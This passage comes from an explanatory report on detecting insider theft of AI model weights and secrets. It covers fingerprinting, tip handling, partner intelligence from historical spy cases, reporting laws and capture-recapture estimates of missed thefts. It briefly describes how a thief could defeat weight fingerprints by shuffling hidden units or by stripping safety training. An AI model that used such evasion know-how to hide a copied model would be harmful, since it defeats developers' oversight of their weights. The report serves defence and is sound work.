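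Zhu and colleagues therefore take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They then check how closely the pairs follow the original order. If the layer had only 10 units, the pairs from two unrelated models would follow that order exactly once in 3.6 million times, because 10 things can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match in order can be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

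Zhu and colleagues also describe a more general test that works with any measure of similarity. The tester shuffles the units of the original model T times and counts how many shuffled copies, k, resemble the suspect at least as closely as the unshuffled original does. The p-value, which is the probability of a match this close between unrelated models, is (k + 1) / (T + 1). If none of 999 shuffled copies resembles the suspect that closely, the p-value is 0.001. Much smaller p-values would require many more shuffles, which is why they prefer pairing the units.

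Researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Few thieves would pay for that much training, since weights are worth stealing largely because they save the cost of training.

A thief can easily defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units and their connections. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues offer another test that realigns the units before comparing them. It identified every related pair of models they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch.

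This sturdier test gives no exact probability of a false match. Its scores for 141 unrelated pairs behaved much as p-values should, but even a test that made no errors on 141 pairs could wrongly match up to about 2% of unrelated pairs, at 95% confidence. That may be enough to open an inquiry but is rather weak evidence for accusing a company of theft.

Zhu and colleagues also treat a model as independent if its training started from new random weights, even if its developer trained it on another model's answers. A new model built with a stolen training method would also count as independent in their tests, so this kind of fingerprinting can reveal stolen weights but not stolen algorithmic secrets.

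### Fingerprinting from the answers

When a suspect model runs behind an online service, investigators can see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends random prompts to the suspect, the original and several unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect's answers match those of each other model. The controls are necessary because unrelated models often give the same answer, for instance when a sentence has only one natural ending.

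In an invented example, the suspect matches the original's continuation on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 540. If the true rate of agreement between unrelated models is 54%, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.54 × 0.46), or about 16. The suspect's 620 matches are 80 more than expected, or about five standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The result is only as reliable as the controls, though. If the suspect's developer happened to use much the same training data as the original's, the suspect could match the original more often than it matches any control, even without theft.

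Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, avoid relying on plain agreement by measuring how each model's answers change when the question changes slightly. Their test has these steps:

- They take the openings of four programming tasks and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
- They collect ten answers to each of the 20 prompts from both models, or 200 answers per model.
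- Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Averaging the ten lists for each prompt and subtracting the average for the unaltered task gives 16 changes per model, which they scale to the same length.
- They subtract each model's average change from all its changes, which leaves what is specific to each altered prompt.
- They multiply each remaining change in one model by the matching change in the other (an inner product) and average the 16 results. A high score suggests that one model derives from the other.

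Han and colleagues tested this on 13 original models and 149 suspects, which included fine-tuned and quantized versions as well as unrelated models. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs matched, the test caught 40% of related pairs. The other methods they compared that use only answers caught 25% to 37%, and one with access to the models' internals caught 63%. They give no separate rate for fine-tuned models.

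These error rates make the test useful for screening but poor as proof. If a developer checked 1,000 online services and one of them ran its stolen model, the test would have a 40% chance of catching that service and would also wrongly match about 10 others. The developer would then need a stronger test, or a court order for the weights, before it could accuse anyone.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They search for prompts that make the original model consistently more likely to produce certain words than others, then check whether a suspect model shows the same pattern. Across about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of five models, they report high detection rates with almost no false matches. The difference in results may be due to the method or the models tested, so a developer should run both methods on altered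 copies of its own model before trusting either.

A developer can also check for a stolen model using the order in which the original saw its training documents, which only the developer knows. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's behaviour reflects that order. An unrelated model's behaviour should not reflect it, so the test gives an exact probability of a chance match. But the test is fairly expensive, and outsiders can't check the result if the training data are secret. The paper suggests disclosing only a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

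Some methods of recognizing a stolen model depend on a feature that the thief may remove for reasons other than avoiding detection. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns that lead models to refuse harmful requests. These patterns stay similar after fine-tuning, quantization and merging with other models, but the match weakens after attacks that break a model's safety training, which a thief who wants help with a weapon would probably use.

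Developers can instead plant a fingerprint in a model's weights, which will then be in any copy made afterwards, though not in copies stolen earlier. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantization, and that most survived fine-tuning on two datasets. If each data centre or early customer had a different fingerprint, the developer might also be able to tell where a leaked copy came from.

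All these tests need a suspect model. A tip or a public release usually provides one, in which case fingerprinting supplies confirming evidence rather than the first sign of theft. A developer could also test every new model that appears, and a match might then be its earliest warning. But if a thief runs the stolen model privately, the developer has nothing to test.

### How to receive a tip

Several of these tips reached the victim through luck or persistence. In the Ding case, the Chinese investment firm that wanted a reference wrote to an address that Ding had supplied, so Google never saw its message. A developer can rely less on luck by publishing one address and telephone number for reports of stolen material and giving them to suppliers, customers and its rivals' legal departments. At least two people should read every message, in case one of them is the thief.

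Many outsiders will still contact people they already know. The job applicant at Avery Dennison spoke to people who wanted to hire him, and the supplier in the invented invoice case emailed the purchasing office. Recruiters, buyers and customer support staff therefore need to know what to forward, and to whom. This includes anything odd, because neither the applicant's withdrawal nor the invoice looked like a report of theft.

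The security team then has to check both the sender and the claim. It should call the sender's organisation on a number it finds independently, because the message may contain a false one. Coca-Cola checked Dirk's claim by confirming that the papers he sent were real. If someone claims to have a model's weights, the developer can ask for the values stored at 100 positions that it chooses. Someone with an exact copy can look them up in minutes, but guessing them all without the file is practically impossible.

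A failed test proves little if the sender never claimed to have a copy. PepsiCo, for example, had only a letter, and a researcher who notices a familiar model online has seen only its answers. The developer should also not tell an unknown sender whether the material is genuine, because confirming that a leaked method is real helps whoever has it.

Hoaxes will outnumber real tips at a well-known company, so the team needs a quick response to every plausible message. A good start is to preserve the relevant logs, which takes minutes and keeps routine deletion from destroying evidence, without accusing anyone, while the team decides what to do. The team can then set a limit, perhaps one working day, for finding any detail it can verify. If the sender wants money, the company should bring in the police before negotiating, as Coca-Cola did.

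A malicious accusation can do more damage than a hoax. A rival that wanted to disrupt a research team could name the team's best engineer as a spy, and the message might look like a real tip. The company should treat the accusation as a reason to check records, not as evidence against the engineer, and should not suspend anyone without independent evidence. If someone may be transferring weights out at that moment, the company can briefly stop all transfers, which protects the weights without singling anyone out.

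Fingerprints need similar caution. *SELF* (2025) warns that some methods let a dishonest accuser search for test inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. A neutral tester should therefore choose the inputs, run the same test on unrelated models and report every attempt, including those that found no match. The accused company may reasonably refuse to hand its weights to a competitor, so both sides must also trust the tester.

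## Intelligence from governments, cloud providers and other companies

Some organisations look for stolen secrets as part of their work. Intelligence agencies recruit sources in foreign governments, the police seize computers, and cloud providers and security firms see activity on thousands of customers' systems. Such partners rarely reveal ordinary business crime (the police gave the first signal in only 2% of cases in ACFE's fraud study), but they matter far more in espionage. According to *Treason 101*, a US government briefing for people with security clearances, defectors from foreign intelligence services or sources inside them gave away about half of the cleared Americans arrested for spying.

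An AI developer that loses secrets to a foreign state may first hear of the theft from its own government. But an agency that learns of a theft has reasons to delay the warning or withhold details, and it may not know who the insider is.

### How partners learn of a theft

Even a careful insider has no control over the people who handle the stolen material afterwards. A foreign intelligence service needs people to translate it, judge whether it is genuine, pay for it and pass it to engineers. Any of them may defect or already be working for someone else, and *Treason 101* points out that the cleverest spy has no protection against them. If such a source saw the stolen documents but never learned who took them, the victim still has to work out who had access.

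Government agencies also catch insiders when they offer secrets to a foreign state. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected public information on 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. Since 1976, at least 16 of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. Each time, the FBI found out, bought the material and arrested them. Another amateur threw classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviet staff thought the package was a bomb and called the Washington fire department, which took it away.

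An AI researcher who offered model weights to a foreign embassy would run the same risk. An offer to a private company abroad would probably be harder to detect, because intelligence agencies can't watch every company as closely as they watch an embassy.

Police who seize a suspect's computer in one investigation may find files stolen from another company, revealing a theft that nobody was looking for. They can easily identify the owner of a document with a company's name on every page, but they may not recognise an unlabelled file of model weights unless the developer has given them a way to check it, such as a hash.

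Cloud providers and security firms can compare activity across many customers. Suppose five companies each employ a remote programmer, and all five programmers connect from the same house. Each company sees one ordinary home connection, but a firm that handles security for all five can see that the programmers share an address. But a provider that rents computers to a thief may know only that the customer is running a large model, not that the model is stolen.

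### What counts of American spies show

*Treason 101* says that 26% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage or attempted espionage over 20 years were caught before they could do any damage, and 47% in their first year. It attributes this to routine surveillance of known foreign intelligence officers. It doesn't give the number of cases or the method behind these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

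Taylor and Snow do not break their counts down by detection channel, but they show that early arrests became more common. The share of detected spies caught during their first attempt rose from 23% in 1945–1977 to 38% from 1978. Taylor and Snow attribute much of the change to a 1978 law that lets a special court secretly authorise wiretaps of foreign agents. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with 177 warrantless surveillances a year approved by attorneys general between 1965 and 1974.

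The law probably helped, but the government also became more willing to prosecute spies in those years. That alone could have raised the share of first attempts if earlier administrations had quietly dismissed amateurs instead of taking them to court.

These figures apply best to an insider who steals for a foreign intelligence service. American agencies have spent decades recruiting sources in such services, but they had much less reason to recruit sources in the small start-ups that interested Linwei Ding. Undetected cases are missing from these figures too, and spies for services where the United States has no good sources may not appear at all.

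### A letter that took almost nine months

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, was caught because a foreign government passed on his letter. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Van Tromp (2021) describes an envelope sent on 1 April 2020 with a return address in Pittsburgh. It contained Navy documents, a memory card and a letter asking the recipients to forward it all to their country's military intelligence agency. The FBI's representative in that country obtained the package on about 20 December, almost nine months later. Van Tromp does not explain the delay. The government may have been considering the offer, or the envelope may have sat unread during the pandemic.

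The sender had not given his name. FBI agents wrote to him on 26 December, posing as the foreign government, and he replied in February under the name Alice. He worried that he might be writing to an adversary and asked for a signal from the country's building in Washington. In late May the FBI placed a signal at a location associated with the country, presumably with its permission. The FBI therefore seems to have needed the foreign government's help long after that government handed over the letter.

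The signal reassured Alice. The FBI paid him $10,000 in cryptocurrency, and on 26 June 2021 agents watched Toebbe leave a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at an agreed spot in West Virginia. His wife, Diana, stood about a metre away and appeared to be keeping watch. The card held design details of the reactors in Virginia-class submarines. The FBI had taken 188 days to identify the letter's author.

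The Navy would have had a hard time catching Toebbe through its own monitoring because his job, according to the Justice Department, gave him access to this kind of information. Toebbe recognised the danger of partner intelligence. He told his supposed buyers that details of his routine might help an investigator if an adversary ever infiltrated their organisation, but he was already writing to the FBI by then.

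Police arrested the couple in October 2021, 105 days after agents first saw them, and both later pleaded guilty. Waiting let the FBI gather more evidence, and it did the Navy little harm because every delivery went to the FBI. An AI developer would find such a wait much harder to accept if the suspect could copy its weights. The developer could ask investigators for permission to remove the suspect's access to the weights, but not the rest of the account's access, on a routine pretext such as a change of storage system.

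### The wrong suspect at the wrong agency

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union three years later. He continued on and off, later for Russia, until February 2001. At least three of the people he betrayed were executed. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains why the FBI took so long to find him.

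In late 1986 the FBI learned that its two most important sources in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been arrested. A six-person task force tried to find out who at the FBI had known about them, but the access records were too poor. It reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, had also betrayed both men, but other losses pointed to a second spy.

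The FBI decided that this second spy also worked at the CIA. It investigated one CIA employee at length and sent prosecutors a 70-page report on him, although some senior managers doubted that he was the right man. It did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff. In late 2000 it received information that led it to Hanssen. Nix, writing for the History television channel, says the FBI paid $7 million for it to a former KGB officer who had obtained material from Russian intelligence headquarters. Hanssen had never told the Russians his name, so the FBI had to identify him from other details in the material. It later cleared the CIA employee.

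The FBI had much cheaper evidence in its own computers. Hanssen made thousands of searches for sensitive information he did not need, and regularly searched the case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages. The system could record all this, but the FBI checked those records only after someone had made an allegation. The inspector general's office concluded that an audit would have marked him as worth investigating.

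In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer, said he was an FBI agent and admitted to having spied for the KGB. Russia responded with a diplomatic protest. The FBI investigated and could have identified him from this clue, but did not.

### A tip from a distrusted company

In one unusual case, a tip from the Russian security firm Kaspersky led to the August 2016 arrest of Harold Martin, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Arkansas Online's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* reports that Kaspersky received odd Twitter messages that year asking to speak to its founder and adding "shelf life, three weeks". Shortly afterwards, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools. Kaspersky's researchers noticed the timing, worked out from public information that the messages came from Martin, and told the NSA.

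Prosecutors said that Martin had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades, 50 times the size of the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Zetter (2019), who broke the story of the tip, concludes that the government's own monitoring had little to do with catching him. That is hard to dispute for the two decades in which he was taking material home. It is less certain for August 2016, because the account of the tip rests on two unnamed people, and the NSA was already searching for the source of the published tools and might have found Martin without the tip. Prosecutors never accused him of giving the material to anyone, and no public evidence showed that he was the Shadow Brokers' source.

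The case resembles both partner intelligence, since Kaspersky investigates hackers for a living, and an external tip, since Martin's messages arrived unsolicited.

### From the agency to the company

An agency that learns of a theft has to decide how much it can safely tell the victim. Suppose its source in a foreign ministry photographs three research documents stolen from an American AI developer, and only six officials in the ministry have seen them. If the agency gives the developer the titles and the developer suspends an engineer the next day, the ministry will suspect that one of the six talked. The agency may therefore wait until more people have seen the documents, or send a warning too vague to be traced to its source.

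Taylor and Snow note that American prosecutors tried the atomic spy Julius Rosenberg without their most damaging evidence, because using it would have revealed the methods they used to obtain it. They add that a government that buys secrets can't be sure they are genuine, and that an open court case helps confirm that they are. Similarly, if a developer reacts publicly to the theft of a training method, the recipient learns that the method is worth trying.

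To protect a source, agencies usually write a second version of a report that leaves the source out. The review of the Hanssen case exists in three versions: 674 pages classified top secret, 383 pages classified secret, and a public summary of 31 pages. A developer with no cleared staff can expect something like the summary. Employees with clearances can read more, but they can't tell uncleared analysts why they want the logs searched.

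The agency also has to choose whom to tell, since the insider may work in security. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and used the FBI's computers to follow the search for him. Once the FBI suspected him, it offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. More than one person should receive such a warning, as with tips from outsiders, so a developer can give agencies two or three contacts in different departments in advance.

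A vague warning is still useful if the developer has good access records. Suppose the agency does send the three titles, and 400, 300 and 250 of the developer's 5,000 staff have opened the respective documents. If people opened them independently, only about one person would have opened all three (5,000 × 0.08 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 1.2). Teams share documents, so the list might contain 50 names, but that is still only 1% of the staff. Investigators hunting for Ames drew up a similar list of 40 CIA employees. The FBI couldn't make such a list in 1987, and neither could a developer that doesn't record who reads its research documents.

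### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers are probably the largest current example of insiders revealed by partners. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes how they get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies. A worker applies under a stolen identity and passes the interview. The employer sends a laptop to an address in its own country, where a paid accomplice keeps it running alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker then controls it from abroad. Some employers have learned that one of their best new recruits was using a false identity.

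The report estimates that these workers have used 15,000 possibly stolen identities and that a typical worker uses three to five at a time. Dividing these figures gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers, and the report puts the number in the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. Employers don't have to disclose that they hired such a worker, so nobody can check the estimate against a count of victims.

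A laptop farm is a good source of evidence because it brings together information from many employers, each of which sees only its own part. In October 2023 the FBI searched the Arizona home of Christina Chapman, who ran one, and seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each laptop with the employer and the false identity used there. Investigators could therefore tell a company which of its employees were using false identities, even if those employees had never set off an alert. Her scheme involved more than 300 American companies.

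Other employers can learn from such a case without hearing from the FBI directly. Indictments and security firms' reports list false names, email addresses and delivery addresses, which a personnel department can compare with its own records. It might find that two new programmers asked for their laptops to be sent to the same house, or that both have their pay sent to an account named in an indictment. Published details soon become less useful, because the workers can read them too. They can also cast suspicion on an innocent person, since a stolen identity belongs to someone who may be applying for jobs under their own name.

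Sometimes a company's own monitoring gives the first signal, and partners help explain it. The security training company KnowBe4 wrote in 2024 that its software had raised an alert when a newly hired engineer's laptop began loading malware. KnowBe4 shared what it had with the FBI and Mandiant, which helped establish that he was North Korean. A North Korean worker who only does the job and collects the salary gives monitoring software much less to detect, which helps explain the long dwell times that Mandiant reports for such workers.

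Most of these workers seem to want the salary. The Verizon researchers could not confirm suggestions that the workers also help North Korean hackers gain access. But the researchers note that some workers have moved towards AI jobs, and any programmer may have access to valuable code. In June 2025 American prosecutors said that one scheme had given a worker access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Frontier model developers that hire remote contractors face the same risk.

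### What AI developers hear from partners

There seems to be no public case in which a government, cloud provider or rival was clearly the first to tell an AI developer that one of its own staff was stealing, though the unidentified sender in the Ding case may have been such a partner. The best-known warning between AI companies concerned copying through a paid service rather than theft by staff. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen accounts, possibly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface the previous autumn. Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider and a major investor at the time, told OpenAI.

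The accounts allegedly collected the model's answers, which another developer can use to train its own model. Nobody had stolen weights or bribed an engineer. The case shows that a cloud provider can notice suspicious activity in a developer's traffic and report it. It is weak evidence that providers can detect insiders, since an employee who copies research notes to a portable drive creates no traffic for them to see.

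Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information about rivals copying their models by using the models' outputs. The forum has not said how many warnings its members have exchanged or whether any were about staff.

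Information sharing by the US government is even harder to assess. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and asked several agencies to help developers protect their work from insiders as well as hackers. Agencies may well be warning developers privately, and neither side has much reason to publicise the warnings, so the absence of public cases by late 2026 is only weak evidence that they are rare.

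### Duties to report stolen weights

Governments can warn other developers about a theft only if they hear of it. Three sets of rules deal with reports of stolen weights.

| Rules | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | When the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
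| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | When there is a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

Under the condition in SB 53, a developer has to report a theft of weights only after the stolen model has contributed to an injury, when a warning is least useful. If an engineer sells weights to a foreign company that runs the model quietly and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft under that provision. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, was broader and would have covered a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred.

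The European code is closer to what other developers would need, because it treats the theft itself as an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not. All three sets of rules focus on weights and on physical or large-scale harm, so a theft of algorithmic secrets like Ding's would probably not trigger any of them.

Governments are required to share little of this information with developers. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary could show developers how common such incidents are, but it would come too late to help them look for the same insider or buyer. The law doesn't require the office to warn other developers, and the European code doesn't promise its signatories warnings in return for their reports. The office must also accept reports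 from the public, so it might hear of a stolen model before the developer does.

### Politics, competition and prejudice

Partner intelligence depends on political relations that a developer can't control. The FBI received Toebbe's letter because one government chose to help another. If he had written to a country on worse terms with the United States, that country might have passed the letter to its military intelligence agency, as he asked. Friendly countries can't always be relied on either. Taylor and Snow list France, Israel, Japan, Germany and South Korea among the countries that had tried to obtain protected American information in the previous 15 years.

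Relations with private partners can also deteriorate. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019) notes that the Department of Homeland Security and Congress each banned Kaspersky's products from federal systems. Both bans came after the company's reported tip about Martin. A foreign firm in Kaspersky's position might hesitate to volunteer another tip, though the government may have had good reasons for the bans, and the tip didn't prove the company harmless.

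US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but it need not stop AI developers from warning each other about attacks. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns, and a 2015 law explicitly protects companies that exchange technical signs of an attack. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so companies can't count on the protection lasting.

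Warning rival developers about a named engineer is riskier than warning them about an account, because they may all refuse to hire her and she may never learn why. Silicon Valley already has a poor record on hiring collusion. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other companies settled a government case over agreements not to approach one another's staff. A safer warning would describe the method, the destination account or the stolen file, and the developer would give names only to the police.

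The most serious objection is that warnings about foreign states can turn into suspicion of foreign-born staff. INSA's *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), a paper from an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, describes the scale of the effort against Chinese espionage at the time. The FBI had more than 2,000 open investigations linked to the Chinese government and opened a new espionage case every ten hours, about 880 a year. A campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, led to more than 180 investigations of scientists at 71 institutions.

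These are counts of investigations, and many of the people investigated had stolen nothing. Several of INSA's examples concern scientists who hid payments or made false statements about their work with China, which is not theft. The Department of Justice ended its China Initiative, the programme behind many such prosecutions, in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese origin unfairly.

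There is some evidence that foreign ties matter. A Defense Department study, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found that American spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign connections. Even so, 65% were born in the United States. Such a difference is almost useless for choosing whom to investigate. If 2,000 of the 5,000 staff at the developer in the earlier example were born abroad and were twice as likely to steal as the others, and there were two thieves in all, about one in 1,750 foreign-born employees would be a thief, compared with one in 3,500 of the rest. A company that watched only its foreign-born staff would put nearly 2,000 innocent people under suspicion and still miss 43% of the thieves on average.

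Evidence about documents, dates and accounts narrows a search far more than a person's birthplace does. It can still point to the wrong person, as it did with the CIA employee in the Hanssen case. The inspector general's office found that the investigators were so committed to their theory that they lost some objectivity. A developer can guard against this by asking someone outside the inquiry to argue for other suspects, and by writing down at the start what evidence would clear the person under suspicion.

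Unfair suspicion would also deprive the company of information. Foreign intelligence services often approach people through relatives or former colleagues in their home country, so foreign-born staff may be the first to learn that a service is interested in the company. They are unlikely to report an approach if they expect to become the main suspects.

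## Choosing and combining channels for each kind of loss

A developer can't afford the best version of every channel, so it has to decide which one to improve next. The share of past cases that each channel revealed is a poor guide to that decision, even where the figures are accurate. That share counts only the cases in which the channel gave the first signal, and it doesn't show what an improvement would cost or whether the signal would come in time.

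### What an improvement is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 50% chance of revealing a given theft, tips from colleagues and outsiders have a 30% chance, and partner intelligence has a 10% chance. If the channels work independently, the probability that all three miss a theft is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315, so the developer detects about 69% of thefts.

If monitoring is always the quickest channel and partners are always the slowest, monitoring gives the first signal in 73% of detected cases, tips in 22% and partners in 5%. Dividing the budget in these proportions would ignore the overlap between channels. Without monitoring, the developer would still detect 37% of thefts, because tips and partners would reveal some of those that monitoring now detects first.

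Suppose the developer can buy one of two improvements. Better software and more analysts would raise the chance that monitoring detects the theft from 50% to 60% and cost $2 million a year. Training and a well-staffed reporting service would raise the chance of a tip from 30% to 50% and cost $600,000. Suppose 60% of monitoring's signals and 5% of tips arrive before the thief has finished copying, while partners' warnings always arrive later.

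| Improvement | Chance of ever detecting the theft | Cost per added percentage point | Chance of detecting it before the copy is complete | Cost per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | | 31% | |
| Monitoring, 50% to 60% | 75% | $320,000 | 37% | $340,000 |
| Tips, 30% to 50% | 78% | $67,000 | 32% | $860,000 |

Improving tips costs much less than monitoring if a late detection is still useful, but monitoring is cheaper if only an early detection will help.

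An extra percentage point of detection in one channel helps only with thefts that the other channels miss. It adds 0.63 points to the total in monitoring (0.7 × 0.9), 0.45 in tips and 0.35 in partner intelligence, so an equal improvement is worth most in the channel that is already strongest. There is still a case for spending on tips, because a developer that has never trained its staff or published a reporting address can probably improve that channel cheaply.

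These estimates hold only if the channels detect thefts independently, and they may well miss the same thieves. In the worst case, tips and partners reveal only thefts that monitoring would have revealed anyway. The combined chance of detection is then 50%, and the $600,000 for better tips buys no extra detections. A new channel adds most when it relies on evidence that the existing channels don't capture. Email monitoring adds little to file-transfer monitoring if the thief avoids both by photographing a screen, but a colleague may see the phone.

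Fraud research gives some support for spreading effort across several channels. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on a mixture of employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on investors, auditors or the financial regulator. People were more likely to speak up if they had good access to information or stood to receive a reward. A developer could offer rewards for useful tips about theft, but it would also receive more bad tips.

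### Estimating the thefts that nobody found

The calculation above needs each channel's chance of revealing a theft, which a developer can't get from its known cases alone. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 50 and find marks on 10, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on two lists of cases.

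Suppose that a group of developers confirms 18 thefts over several years. Monitoring found 12 of them and people found 9, including 3 that both found. The cases people found serve as the second sample. Monitoring had found 3 of those 9, which suggests that it finds about a third of all thefts. If its 12 cases are a third of the total, there were 36 thefts, and half of them remain unknown.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies such methods to deaths in Gaza and derives the formula from the expected overlap. If the two channels independently find each of N thefts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both will find N × p₁ × p₂ of them on average. Substituting 12/N for p₁, 9/N for p₂ and 3 for the overlap gives N = 12 × 9 / 3 = 36.

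The number of missing cases can also be estimated directly, with a formula that *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses for deaths that appear in neither official nor church records. The formula multiplies the number of cases found only by one source by the number found only by the other, then divides by the number found by both. Here that is 9 × 6 / 3 = 18.

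With so few cases the simple estimate tends to be too high, and statisticians often use a correction by Douglas Chapman. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result: (13 × 10) / 4 − 1 = 31.5. The estimate is still very uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out the usual formula for its variance:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

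Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each channel found and m is the overlap. For the thefts, the variance is about 88 and the standard error about 9.4, which gives a 95% interval from 13 to 50. Since 18 thefts are already known, the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 32 missed thefts. That paper had far more data. Its two automated searches of 2,000 betting markets flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 flagged by both, and its interval was 78 to 104.

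One decision by an investigator can considerably change the estimate for the thefts. If the overlap were 4 instead of 3, with the same totals for each channel, Chapman's estimate would fall from 31.5 to 25. With an overlap of 2, it would rise to 42.

### Clumsy thieves and borrowed discoveries

A larger error arises because some thieves are easier to catch than others. Suppose there are 100 thieves, of whom 20 are clumsy and 80 are careful. Monitoring and people each catch half of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones, so each channel finds 10 + 4 = 14. On average, both channels find the same 5.2 thieves, nearly all of them clumsy. The simple estimate is then 14 × 14 / 5.2, or about 38 thieves. The company would know of about 23 and believe it had missed 15, when it had missed 77.

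This happens even if the two channels never influence each other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two independent sources produce dependent lists if some individuals are easier to catch than others in both. This bias does not arise if the difference affects only one source. A developer could therefore improve the estimate by investigating a random sample of staff thoroughly enough to find careful thieves as often as clumsy ones. That would be expensive and intrusive, and a very careful thief might still go undetected.

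Lists also become dependent when one channel passes its discoveries to the other, which *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) calls communication between lists. This often happens in insider cases, where a tip leads an analyst to search the logs and find the transfer, and the case file credits both channels. Counting such cases as overlap makes the estimate too low. In the Ding case, the uploads of 2022 and 2023 belong only on the people's list, because Google searched its logs after someone had told it about his company.

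Each channel must therefore have had a fair chance of finding each case independently. For a case that began with a tip, an analyst who hasn't heard about it could run the company's alert rules on the old logs and check whether they flag the thief. The reverse check is harder. If an alert leads to a dismissal within two days, colleagues have had no time to report anything, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. An investigator can ask them afterwards what they had noticed, but people easily convince themselves that they had been suspicious.

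The estimate excludes some thefts. If an engineer copied one file at home and told nobody, no colleague could ever report it, so the theft could not appear on both lists.

Public health researchers have the same trouble with doctors who report one case to several registers. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), the simple estimate often fails in their field because a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need another source to check two against each other. Partner intelligence could be the third source here,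 but it would contribute very few cases. The Bohol researchers used a simpler remedy, merging two sets of official records that depended heavily on each other and comparing the result with church records.

No single developer is likely to have 18 confirmed thefts. It could practise on lesser breaches, such as unapproved uploads, or an industry body could pool anonymous counts from several companies. The result is useful mainly as a warning. If an estimate that is probably too low still implies that half the thefts went undetected, the company has no grounds for assuming that few thefts occurred in a year when it detected few.

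### Model weights

For weights, the alert has to come before enough of the file has left to be useful. Without a cap on outgoing data, only software that blocks the connection itself is fast enough. Developers should therefore spend first on closing unmonitored routes and lowering the cap on outgoing data.

Colleagues can still help by reporting warning signs, which can appear days before any copying starts. They may notice that somebody who has never handled weights is asking for permission to copy them, or is asking which storage systems the security team watches.

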